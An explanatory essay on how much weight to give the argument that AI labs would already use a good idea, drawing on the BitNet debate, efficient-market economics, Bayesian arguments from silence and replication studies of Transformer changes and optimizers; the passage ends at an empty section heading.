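# How much weight to give the argument that AI labs would already use a good idea

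## The argument and its three versions

The argument from non-use is that if an idea for building AI systems were any good, the leading AI labs would already be using it, so an idea that nobody sees them using is probably bad. Labs here are the companies that train leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The argument is appealing because labs employ many capable researchers, spend heavily on computing and compete hard with one another. People apply it to research proposals, choices about what to work on, and measures meant to make AI safer.

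A short exchange on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, contains the argument in its everyday form. The topic was BitNet, a Microsoft method for training language models with very coarse numbers. A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, and each weight usually takes up 16 bits of memory. The method in *BitNet* (2025) allows each weight only three values (minus one, zero and plus one) from the start of training. Three values need about 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. A model with 100 billion weights would therefore shrink from about 200 gigabytes to about 20, and most of its multiplications would become additions. Microsoft has released a model of this kind, *BitNet b1.58 2B4T*, with 2 billion weights, and says that a 100-billion-weight variant could produce 5 to 7 tokens a second on ordinary processors. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

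That speed doesn't show how good a model that large would be. The commenter LuxBennu, who runs large models on a home computer, praised the software and wrote that someone now had to train the model. Another user replied that Microsoft had already spent about two years with the chance to prove its own thesis, and asked, "are you really saying they haven't tried so far?"

All the evidence in the reply is about Microsoft's behaviour, and the reply makes no claim about three-valued weights. It assumes that Microsoft tried the method at large scale and that the public would have heard if it had succeeded.

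### What a lab does, and what counts as use

Labs build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. To get this text, labs scan physical books and pay experts to write and label data, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke. Some labs add mid-training, which uses a smaller and more selected body of text. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Trainers give the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. An outsider's proposal may change any of these stages, for example the number format, as BitNet does, the choice of text, or the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

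A lab normally tries a change on small models before risking it in a large training run. These trials compete for computing power with one another and with the large runs, so a lab can test only some of its researchers' ideas. Small trials can also be misleading, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. An idea may therefore be unused because it failed its test or because the lab hasn't tested it yet.

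Here, a lab "uses" an idea if the idea is a regular part of how it trains or runs the models it offers to customers. A research paper by a lab's employees or a small demonstration model does not count. Microsoft demonstrated BitNet by releasing a 2-billion-weight model, but that release does not show that any lab relies on BitNet. Labs also keep much of their method private, so they can use an idea without outsiders knowing.

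### Three conclusions from one premise

People who observe that no lab uses an idea go on to draw quite different conclusions from it.

**The failure version** is that the idea does not work, because someone at a lab must have thought of it, tried it and got disappointing results. The Hacker News reply is an example.

In the **replaceability version**, the idea works, but labs will soon find it anyway, so a person who develops or publishes it changes little. Researchers who worry about speeding up AI rely on this claim when they defend publishing. It also recurs in the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.

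**The cost version** concludes that a safety measure labs don't use is not worth the money, computing power or loss of model quality it would involve, even if it works well.

A proposal called alignment pretraining shows how the cost version can arise. Its proponents want to put many examples of AI systems behaving well into the pretraining text, instead of leaving good behaviour to post-training. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea to a paper of February 2023. The next academic paper directly on the subject came 26 months later. An observer in 2024 could easily have taken this gap as a sign that the method cost too much. Some researchers took a similar view. A 2021 paper on adjusting models after pretraining had dismissed the pretraining route as impractical, and a later paper cited in the survey described it as "not particularly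 cost-effective and feasible".

Then a group from Geodesic Research, Cambridge, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. Extra text about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9% before post-training, and much of the advantage survived post-training. Adding the text only during mid-training gave about half the benefit with a tenth of the data. Scores on broad tests of ability barely changed, so the main drawbacks were the work of writing the text and the computation needed to train on it. These models are small by a lab's standards, and the drawbacks could differ at full scale. Still, nobody could have learned what they were from the labs' inaction. The survey's evidence that labs had since become interested consists mostly of hirings, a researcher's writing and talk, and a job advertisement, none of which counts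 as use in the sense above.

The failure and replaceability versions cannot both be right about the same idea, because the first treats non-use as a sign that the idea is bad and the second assumes that the idea is good but labs have not got to it yet. They are easy to confuse in conversation because both lead to the advice not to pursue the idea. Someone who has just lost the argument about whether an idea works can switch to arguing that labs will inevitably use it, without noticing that they have abandoned their first claim.

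### The banknote on the pavement

Economists have an old joke about this kind of reasoning. In Berk's version (*A Critique of the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, 2008), a finance professor and a student are out walking when the student bends to pick up a $100 bill from the ground. The professor says not to bother, because "if that really was a $100 bill it would already be picked up".

The joke targets the efficient market hypothesis, the view that competition among traders moves prices until nobody can predict them from the information available. Berk, who teaches finance, tells the joke and then asks the class whether anybody has found $100 in the street. In a class of about 100, one or two students usually have. Berk's point is that such finds are rare, because people seldom drop that much money and the finder has to be the first to come along.

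The professor in the joke also ignores how easy it is to check. Dropped banknotes are rare, which is a good reason not to spend the afternoon searching for one, but a much weaker reason to ignore something that already looks like a banknote when checking takes only a moment. Research ideas are harder to check, because many look good on paper and then fail, and testing one may take a great deal of computing power. The professor's attitude therefore makes more sense when the test is a training run for a model with 100 billion weights than when it is an afternoon's experiment on a small model.

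Berk also notes that a trader who finds a profitable strategy has a strong reason to hide it, because rivals who learn of it will compete the profit away. So outsiders who see no such strategies learn little about whether any exist. The same is true of a training method that gives one lab an edge.

Bai Li, who has a PhD in computational linguistics from the University of Toronto, applied the hypothesis to research in a LessWrong post. Li compares an open problem that someone could reasonably solve to a mispriced share. A researcher exploits it by publishing the solution, and then nobody else can publish the same paper. Li's example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that beat earlier results across the standard language tests. Researchers rushed to apply it to every important problem in the field, and by the middle of 2019 the straightforward applications had been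 done.

Li's resulting rule of thumb is that an idea is probably not a real opening if it is fairly obvious and the tools for it have existed for about three years or more. The chances are much better if the tools are months old, if the work needs data or resources that nobody else has, or if it needs an unusual combination of insights. Li adds that an outsider who thinks everyone has missed something is nearly always wrong, but an expert in a field that only a handful of people understand will sometimes see a real gap before others close it.

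The rule does not settle the BitNet case. The replying user counted two years, which is short of Li's three. Also, few organisations have the resources to train a model with 100 billion weights, so the absence of one shows little about what most researchers think of the idea and more about the few companies that could afford to try.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern makes an even more expensive proposal, which is to train models far larger than today's on small, varied collections of text, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. Gwern hopes such a model would memorise less and generalise more as people do. By Goedecke's description, labs do roughly the reverse, training fairly small models on huge amounts of data. Gwern answers the argument from non-use in advance. Gwern says there is essentially no research on language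 models above 10 trillion weights, because an influential result on how to divide computing power between model size and data gave researchers a reason to stop enlarging models. Early trials would also look like failures, since the payoff comes late. Gwern still rates the proposal as "unlikely" to be right, but bases that rating on the idea's own merits, not on the fact that labs haven't used it.

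How far Li's picture applies to labs depends on how they are rewarded. Academics race because only the first paper earns the credit, whereas a lab gains from a better model even if it neither had the idea first nor publishes it. After the statistician Radford Neal replied with examples of good methods that had gone unused for decades, Li agreed that the hypothesis holds more for incremental research than for groundbreaking ideas. For incremental work, Li estimated that if a typical paper at the main language-processing conferences had not appeared, someone else would almost certainly have published something very similar within one or two years.

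### Efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy

The versions of the argument rely on different meanings of "the market is efficient." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished three of these meanings in 2017.

*Efficiency* means that you cannot predict the error. The price of a Microsoft share may turn out to be badly wrong, but you cannot tell in advance which way it will be wrong on average. Suppose you think the share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so you have no reason to buy or sell. Efficiency depends on the observer, so a price may be efficient for a member of the public but not for a company insider.

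*Inexploitability* is a weaker claim: you may see the error and still have no way to profit from it. Yudkowsky's example is Color Labs, a photo-sharing start-up that raised $41 million. Onlookers on Hacker News predicted its failure, and the team eventually sold itself to Apple for $7 million. The onlookers could not profit from their prediction. To profit from a fall in price, an investor borrows shares, sells them and buys them back more cheaply later, and nobody could do that with shares in a private start-up.

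*Adequacy* means that every cheap, known improvement has already been made. Yudkowsky's wife had winter depression that did not respond to the standard treatment, a bright lamp for half an hour a day. He looked for studies of much stronger light, found none, and hung about 130 bright LED bulbs around their flat. Her symptoms mostly went away. One patient without a comparison group cannot establish that a treatment works, but the case raises the question of whether medicine would already have tested something so simple. Adequacy is always relative to a rate of exchange, such as dollars per life saved. A health system might take every chance to save a life for $10 and still miss many chances to save one for $10,000.

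The failure version depends on adequacy in model performance, meaning that labs have already picked up improvements as large and as cheap to test as the one in question. That is plausible for a large gain that a small experiment would reveal, but less so for a small gain or one that appears only after a huge training run. Treating the labs' silence as an expert verdict also requires efficiency, because it assumes that an outsider could not predict which kinds of idea labs underrate. In the stock market, anyone who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it, which pushes prices towards efficiency. An outsider who thinks a lab underrates an idea can't do the equivalent without raising the money to train a rival model.

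The replaceability version requires inexploitability. Labs can be missing something today, as long as enough capable people are pursuing the same gain that no single person stays ahead for long. This version also requires an estimate of how long someone could stay ahead. If Li's figure of one or two years were right for some idea, publishing it now would bring it forward by about that much, and whether this "changes little" would depend on what happens in the meantime.

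The cost version also needs adequacy, measured as safety gained for a given cost, but competition gives less support for it. Yudkowsky argues that rivals use up the opportunities to gain what they compete for, but can leave other valuable things undone. In his simplified picture of academic research, scientists pursue citations and funders pursue prestige, so a project that would save many lives but bring neither may not get done. Labs compete for better models and paying customers, which gives them a reason to adopt safety measures that also improve the product. Whether they adopt a measure that only makes the model safer depends on how much their managers and customers care about safety for its own sake, and on what the law requires.

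## Theory: what non-use can show, and when markets are efficient

Suppose you think a proposed training method has a 10% chance of being good, and then you learn that no lab uses it, as far as outsiders can tell. Competition between labs is a reason to lower your estimate, but how much to lower it depends on how likely you would be to see the method in use if it were good.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest here in terms of odds. A 10% chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. To update on an observation, you multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the idea is good divided by its probability if the idea is bad. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 nearly rules the idea out. A good idea here is one that would improve a lab's models, or make them safer, by enough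 to justify its cost.

### Five steps from a good idea to visible use

Outsiders see a good idea in use only if five things happen. Someone at a lab thinks of the idea or reads about it. The lab tests it properly, recognises from the results that it works, and adopts it. Finally, the use becomes visible outside the lab. Each step gets a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the figure for adoption is the chance that a lab adopts an idea it has already tested and found good. Multiplying the five gives the chance of seeing a good idea in use, and the remainder is the chance of seeing nothing:

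P(no visible use, if good) = 1 − (thought of × tested × recognised × adopted × visible)

Labs also adopt some bad ideas, perhaps after a lucky test. If "false adoption" is the chance of that, then

P(no visible use, if bad) = 1 − (false adoption × visible)

and the likelihood ratio is the result for good ideas divided by the result for bad ones.

Historians face a similar problem when a writer fails to mention an event. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes a method by the philosopher Timothy McGrew for judging such silences. It multiplies the probabilities that the writer noticed the event, that he then recorded it, and that the record survived and reached modern historians. If each probability is 0.9, the writer's silence raises the chance that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, the chance rises from 50% to less than 60%, so silence can be weak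 evidence even when each step is fairly likely.

Milstead's own example involves two witnesses. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, an early bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. This argument needs six steps, three for each witness. If each step has a probability of 0.6, the silence barely changes a 50% estimate that Papias knew the Gospels. People who follow AI from outside often reason in the same way, concluding that a lab doesn't use a method because no journalist, former employee or forum poster has reported that it does. Their single figure for visibility has to combine the chances that each person in a chain would have noticed the news and passed it on.

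### Three worked cases

The inputs below are made-up numbers that illustrate the formula, not estimates of what labs do. Each case starts from a 10% chance that the idea is good.

| | Cheap training trick | Same trick, mostly hidden | Costly safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought of | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Tested properly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Recognised | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Adopted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
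| Visible | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| False adoption | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| No visible use, if good | 0.446 | 0.877 | 0.975 |
| No visible use, if bad | 0.955 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Chance that the idea is good | 4.9% | 9.0% | 9.8% |

For the cheap trick, the probabilities of the five steps multiply to about 0.554, which leaves a 0.446 chance of seeing no use if the trick is good. If it is bad, the chance is 1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.955. Seeing no use therefore multiplies the odds that the trick is good by 0.446 ÷ 0.955, or about 0.47, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 0.052 to 1. The argument from non-use has real force here, since it roughly halves the probability that the trick is good, from 10% to 4.9%. But the inputs are generous, with every step nearly always succeeding.

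When the trick is mostly hidden, the labs behave exactly as before but outsiders see less, so the chance drops only to 9.0%. Visibility is likely to be lowest for the ideas that give a lab an edge. *The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference* calls such visibility "epistemic coverage", a notion from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A source covers a subject well if, for most claims about it, relying on the source gives you evidence for the claim when, and only when, the claim is true. Outsiders have good coverage of the number format in a model with downloadable weights, but much poorer coverage of how a lab chose its pretraining text.

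With the costly safety measure, a lab may never test it properly, may miss the benefit because safety is hard to measure, or may know that it works and still not use it. The probabilities of the five steps multiply to only 0.025. An outsider should therefore expect to see no use whether the measure is good or bad, so seeing none barely changes the 10% estimate.

Non-use would be close to decisive only if the steps were very reliable. Even if labs never adopt bad ideas, each of the five steps needs a probability of about 0.98 for non-use to cut the odds to a tenth of their starting value. Visible use is much stronger evidence than its absence. An outsider who saw labs using the cheap trick should multiply the odds by 0.554 ÷ 0.045, or about 12, which raises a probability of 10% to 58%.

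### Doubt that was there already

The safety measure has about a 90% chance of being bad, but the estimate would be nearly the same without knowing that no lab uses it. It comes almost entirely from the base rate, which is the share of proposed ideas of a given kind that work when properly tested. The example assumes a base rate of 10%, but controlled tests could supply a measured figure.

The source of the doubt affects how a person should respond to new results. Suppose a small experiment goes well, and such a result is five times as likely for a good idea as for a bad one. The probability that the safety measure is good then rises from 9.8% to about 35%. A person who believes that labs have already tried and rejected the measure will be tempted to dismiss the result, even though almost none of the original doubt came from the labs' not using it.

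People can also easily count non-use twice, because they often estimate the base rate from ideas that labs ignored and that came to nothing. If 10% is the success rate among ideas that no lab uses, 10% is the final answer. Multiplying the odds by 0.47 to get 4.9% would count the same evidence again.

It is also usually a mistake to consider the lack of good arguments on only one side of a question. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, proved that failing to find a good argument for a hypothesis can justify lowering its probability. Their conditions are fairly weak. You must be unsure how many good arguments exist, and a larger number must make it more likely both that the hypothesis is true and that you would have found one. But they concede that the same reasoning can count against the opposite hypothesis if you have found no good argument for that either.

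Outsiders often see no sign that labs use an idea and no report that it failed. How much the missing report matters depends on how often labs publish failures. Take the cheap trick again, and assume that labs report one in ten of the ideas that fail their tests, including good ideas they misjudge. Counting the missing report as well as the non-use raises the likelihood ratio only from 0.47 to about 0.50. If labs reported eight in ten, the ratio would be almost exactly 1, because a lab would probably have reported the failure of a bad idea. Non-use without a report would then be almost no evidence against the idea. So the argument from non-use is stronger when labs don't publish their failures, provided that outsiders can still see their successes.

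### Five labs are not five tests

The table treats the labs as a single body. Suppose instead that the cheap trick's figures apply to each of five labs, and that the labs decide independently. The chance of seeing no use of a good trick at any of them is then 0.446 to the fifth power, or about 0.018, compared with about 0.79 for a bad trick. The ratio of these chances falls to 0.022, and the probability that the trick is good falls to about 0.25%.

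However, labs do not decide independently. Researchers move between them, read the same papers, use similar tools and hold the same beliefs about what is worth trying. Gwern blames the neglect of very large models on an influential result about how to divide computing power, which would have discouraged every lab at once.

Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that a shared belief stops all five labs from trying a good trick, while each lab's overall chance of visible use stays at 0.554. The chance of seeing no use of a good trick rises from 0.018 to about 0.20. The ratio becomes about 0.25, and the probability that the trick is good becomes 2.8%, about eleven times the figure for independent labs. Adding more labs with the same shared belief cannot lower the chance of seeing no use below 0.20. Evidence from another lab is worth most when that lab has different people, different hardware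 or a different theory of what makes models improve.

### Someone has to pay for the checking

Whether to give the testing step 0.8 or 0.3 depends largely on incentives, which economists have studied most closely in financial markets. A share price is hard to beat when many informed people trade the share, betting against a wrong price is cheap, the bet pays off soon, and the winner keeps the profit.

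Lab research meets these conditions unevenly. Only a few organisations can train a leading model, although each employs many researchers with their own ideas. Researchers can test a change to the learning rate quickly and cheaply on a small model, but testing a method that helps only at full scale is slow and expensive. A lab keeps much of the gain from a better product, at least until rivals copy it, but much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who pay the lab nothing.

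Even a market that meets all four conditions cannot be perfectly efficient if information costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz argued this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Their model has a safe asset and a risky one, whose return is θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who pay buy more when θ is high, which pushes up the price. The others try to infer θ from the price. They can't do this exactly, because the supply of the risky asset also varies at random, so a high price may reflect good news or a shortage. As more traders pay, the price reveals more about θ, and each of them gains less by paying. The market settles where traders are equally well off whether or not they pay.

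Now take away the random supply. If anyone pays to learn θ, the price reveals it completely, so each paying trader could save c by stopping. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing about θ and, provided c is low enough, someone can gain by starting. Neither situation can last. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that a working market has an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices stay wrong by enough to reward the people who check them. When some traders pay and others don't, the share of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal is

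1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. With n = 1 and a × c = 0.05, the price leaves about 10.5% of the variation in θ unexplained. Doubling the cost of information raises that to about 22%. Randomness in supply does not appear in the formula because, when the price is noisier, just enough more traders buy information to cancel the noise.

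Labs' choices, like prices, carry information only if somebody has done the work of gathering it. If every researcher assumed that someone else had already checked, few ideas would be tested. For the cheap trick, cutting the probability of testing from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.97, so non-use would lower the 10% prior only to 9.8%. People would not notice the change, since they would still see no lab using the trick. As Grossman and Stiglitz point out, traders hold identical beliefs both when all of them are informed and when none of them is. Agreement among labs could likewise mean that all of them have tested an idea or that none has. The argument from non-use is therefore most reliable when few researchers treat it as a reason to skip testing.

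Neglect should partly correct itself, because good ideas that nobody has tested become more rewarding to test. *How Competitive is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2024) measured a similar correction among institutional investors in American shares. Over 20 years, many investors moved to passive strategies, which do not react to whether a share looks cheap. The paper compared how the same investor behaved in shares where the other holders responded more or less strongly to prices. It found that the remaining investors traded more aggressively but made up only about two-thirds of the lost responsiveness to price, whereas the usual view of financial markets predicts that they would make up all of it. Active investing had fallen by 32%, and demand for individual shares had become 11% less responsive to price.

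These figures are about trading rather than research, and they measure how strongly investors react to prices, not how carefully they investigate companies. Investors can also see a price and react to it, while researchers have no public number showing that an idea is untested, so the correction could well be weaker in AI research.

### Bets that informed people avoid

Even when people can see a wrong price and are able to bet against it, the bet may be too risky to make. In finance, an arbitrageur buys an asset where it is cheap and sells the same or a very similar asset where it is expensive. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why real arbitrage, unlike the textbook version, takes money and carries risk. In its example, two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London,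 sells in Frankfurt and puts down deposits of 6,500 marks. When the prices meet, the trader gains 5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must immediately find another 5,000 marks. A trader who can't has to close the position at a loss, despite being right that the prices would eventually meet.

The problem is worse when traders invest other people's money, as they usually do. Arbitrage requires specialist knowledge, so investors often can't assess the trade itself and instead judge the trader by recent results. When a mispricing grows, the trade offers a better return than before, but the investors see a loss and may withdraw their money. Shleifer and Vishny report that many funds bought American bank shares as prices fell in 1990 and 1991. Prices kept falling, and many of the funds did not survive long enough to profit from the recovery.

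A lab researcher with an unusual idea is in a similar position, because the researcher has the specialist knowledge but a manager controls the computing power. If the idea makes a model worse before it makes it better, the manager sees poor results and has to decide whether to blame the idea or the researcher. Shleifer and Vishny mention the same problem inside trading firms, where a boss who doubts a subordinate's ability may close a losing position before the outcome is clear. A large lab can withstand failed experiments more easily than a small fund can withstand losses, but its researchers still compete for the same machines.

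Shleifer and Vishny use this account to predict that arbitrage will concentrate where traders can estimate an asset's value with some confidence and collect their profit quickly. Bond markets fit, since the payments on a bond are nearly certain, and so do currency markets when a central bank is defending an artificial exchange rate. Shares fit less well. Buying shares that look cheap relative to company earnings or assets had historically beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but the odds of doing so were only about 60% over a single year and much better over five. A manager whose clients may leave after one bad year has reason to avoid the strategy even if it works.

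More time doesn't always settle whether an idea works. In lecture slides on the limits of arbitrage, Franzoni (2026) describes a trading strategy whose excess returns were still statistically weak after 16 years. Uncertainty about whether it was profitable at all deterred traders more than any other obstacle.

Labs should therefore come closest to efficiency on changes they can test clearly on a small model within days. High estimates for testing and recognition are reasonable for these changes. The estimates should be lower when the gain is small or appears only at full scale, or when a partial version of the idea does harm. Many safety measures are also harder to evaluate because the event they are meant to prevent may be rare or may not have happened yet.

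### How long a published gain lasts

Publication ought to remove some of these obstacles, because everyone can then read about the opportunity. Finance offers an unusually good test, since anyone with the data can calculate what a strategy would have earned before and after publication. McLean and Pontiff did this for 97 predictors of share returns from 80 academic studies in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). A typical predictor ranks companies by a characteristic such as size or recent performance. For most of the predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest expected returns, according to the original study, and selling the fifth with the lowest.

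| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 0.582% |
| After those data end, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

After allowing for differences between the predictors, McLean and Pontiff put the fall in returns at 26% before publication and 58% after it, both relative to the original data. The 26% is an upper limit on how much of the original return was a statistical fluke. When many researchers search the same data, some of the patterns they find will be accidents that don't continue into new data. The true share may be lower, because some traders probably learned of the results before publication. McLean and Pontiff estimate that traders removed the remaining 32 percentage points by acting on the published work.

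Traders did take up published ideas, but not completely and not at once. If the whole 26% was due to chance, about 57% of the genuine return still remained after publication, over a period that averaged 13 years. Returns in the first two years after publication were no lower than shortly before it, but they fell in the third and fourth years. McLean and Pontiff warn that these yearly figures are imprecise, but they can firmly reject both the view that publication changed nothing and the view that it wiped out the returns.

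The pattern across predictors fits the theory of limited arbitrage. Returns fell most for the predictors that originally had the highest returns, either because traders went after the largest gains first or because the most impressive results contained the most luck. Returns stayed higher where the strategy required shares that were hard to trade or whose prices moved unpredictably. Some of the remaining returns may be fair compensation for risk rather than a free gain.

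Later research suggests that the decline has become steeper. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* measured how far each predictor's risk-adjusted returns fell in data outside the original sample. The fall was five percentage points larger for each later year of publication, and publication year alone explained 30% of the variation between predictors. This trend could mean that traders have become quicker to use published results, that researchers have searched the data harder and published more flukes, or both.

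For AI research, the figures give some reason to doubt a claimed large, cheap improvement that has been public for many years and that no lab uses. They give much less reason to think that labs must have already found every useful idea in print. A trader can act on a published predictor with public data and a brokerage account, but a lab has to rebuild a published method inside its own system, use computing power to test it, and give up another experiment to make room.

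## Controlled tests: how often proposed improvements work

Papers that propose a change to language models nearly always report that the change helped. A few research groups have tested many published changes by rebuilding them in one codebase and comparing each with the same baseline model, and most of the changes did not help. This is the best evidence for doubting an untried idea, and it doesn't depend on knowing which methods labs use.

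### More than 40 changes to the Transformer

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, a design from 2017. A Transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every token draws on information from other tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes each token separately. By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to this design, but the most widely used models contained few of them.

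*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer against a baseline model with 223 million weights. The variants learned from the same text as the baseline with almost the same settings, and most had about as many weights or used about as much computation. The paper compared the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

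Most variants did no better than the baseline, and many did worse. The successes included SwiGLU, a different function in the feedforward step, and RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep the numbers passing between layers at a steady size. Some other gains came from making the model larger or slower. Several came from changes that researchers had first developed in the same software, which suggests that an improvement can depend on details of the surrounding code.

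Faulty copies of the original methods could have produced the same result, so the group asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Poor settings could also have been the cause, so the group tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The best one lowered its loss, the error in predicting text, from 2.40 to 2.265. The ordinary Transformer reached a lower loss, 2.182, after the same amount of training.

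SwiGLU and RMSNorm were good ideas, and labs have since made them standard parts of language models, so any newer idea has to beat a stronger baseline.

### Nineteen newer changes

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with more recent ideas. They tested 19 changes against a baseline, which the paper counts as a 20th method. The baseline had 1.2 billion weights and followed the design of Meta's Llama 2. Every variant learned from the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, with the same settings and almost exactly the same amount of computation. The researchers compared average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

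Training the same model from different random numbers gives slightly different scores, so the researchers trained the baseline three times to measure this noise. Its scores averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, so they treat gains under about half a point as possible luck. Of the 19 changes, seven fell within two standard deviations of the baseline, six scored lower and six scored higher.

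Some of those six could still be flukes. If each of 19 useless changes has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. The researchers therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Two improvements still passed: Softpick, which makes the attention step ignore tokens that would otherwise get a below-average share of attention, and HybridNorm, which normalizes the model's internal values before the attention step but after the feedforward step.

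The researchers then trained models with 12 of the changes at 3 billion weights. HybridNorm diverged with all three random starting points they tried, meaning that its calculations broke down and training could not continue. That left Softpick as the only one of the 19 changes to pass both stages. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Model | 1.2 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
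| Baseline | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| Softpick | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| HybridNorm | 49.0% | diverged |
| QK-Norm | 48.8% | 51.3% |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| Hyper-connections | 46.3% | diverged |
| Attention residuals | 42.2% | 43.2% |
| Sigmoid attention | 32.2% | 31.9% |

One success in 19 is about 5%, but that probably underestimates how many of the changes help. The Bonferroni correction guards against false successes, but it also discards small real gains. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion weights completed training at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of them, QK-Norm with GeGLU, had been within the noise in the smaller test.

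If all seven gains are real, the success rate is 37%. However, the researchers trained the larger baseline only once, and if that run happened to go badly, every method compared with it would look better than it is. Three of the seven also share a component, QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that determine how much one token attends to another.

The evidence for Softpick is also weaker than it first appears, because three runs give only a rough measure of noise. Comparing three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Correcting for the 19 changes tested multiplies this by 19, to 0.10, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The study therefore supports a base rate anywhere from about 5% to 37%, depending on the standard of proof, and even the 5% figure is somewhat uncertain.

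The 2021 results fall within that range. Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements among the 40 or more changes tested that year, or roughly 12%. Neither study chose its ideas at random. The Tencent study included only changes with at least one published test on a model with half a billion weights or more. An idea that exists only as a proposal has had no such test, so it is probably less likely to work.

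### Faster optimizers and a badly tuned rival

An optimizer is the rule that decides how much to change each weight after the model has processed a batch of text. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, and many papers have proposed replacements that they describe as 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025, revised 2026), compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned every optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no further change helped. They measured each rival's speed by how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

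No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best optimizers, such as Muon, treat each matrix of weights as a unit instead of adjusting every weight separately. Their speedup shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size Muon no longer improved scores on practical tests, averaging 66.98% against AdamW's 67.15%. Extrapolating from 16 runs, the researchers predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

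Many of the original claims relied on a weak baseline. Several papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. On a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast. Some of the promised gain was therefore real, but it came from correcting a setting rather than from the new optimizer.

In June 2026 Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, reported that a simple constraint restored much of Muon's lost advantage. Trainers normally use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The new method, Hyperball, instead keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed:

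new W = R × N(W − η × R × N(u))

Here W is the matrix, u is the change Muon computes, η is the learning rate and R is W's size at the start of training. N rescales a matrix to size 1, where size means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each step therefore moves W a set distance in the direction Muon gives and then returns it to its original size.

The constraint helps because modern models rescale the numbers passing between layers. Doubling every weight in a matrix often leaves the model's output almost unchanged, so the output depends mainly on the proportions between the weights. A step of a given length changes those proportions less when the weights are large. Weight decay therefore controls the speed of learning indirectly, through the size of the weights, while Hyperball lets the trainer set that speed directly.

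In models with 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while Muon with weight decay was about 10% faster. Hyperball's lead grew with longer training. In a run with 8 billion weights, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. That run is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the settings for both optimizers by hand, which the first paper had shown to be unreliable.

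In 2025 a sceptic could cite the first paper, in which Muon's promised doubling of speed shrank to a 10% gain under a fair test. But that paper tested only Muon with weight decay, and within a year a short addition to the method had doubled or tripled the gain. A careful negative result should lower confidence in the exact method tested more than in close variants of it. Meanwhile, some labs had begun training large models with Muon despite its modest result in the first paper.

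### What companies find when they test their own ideas

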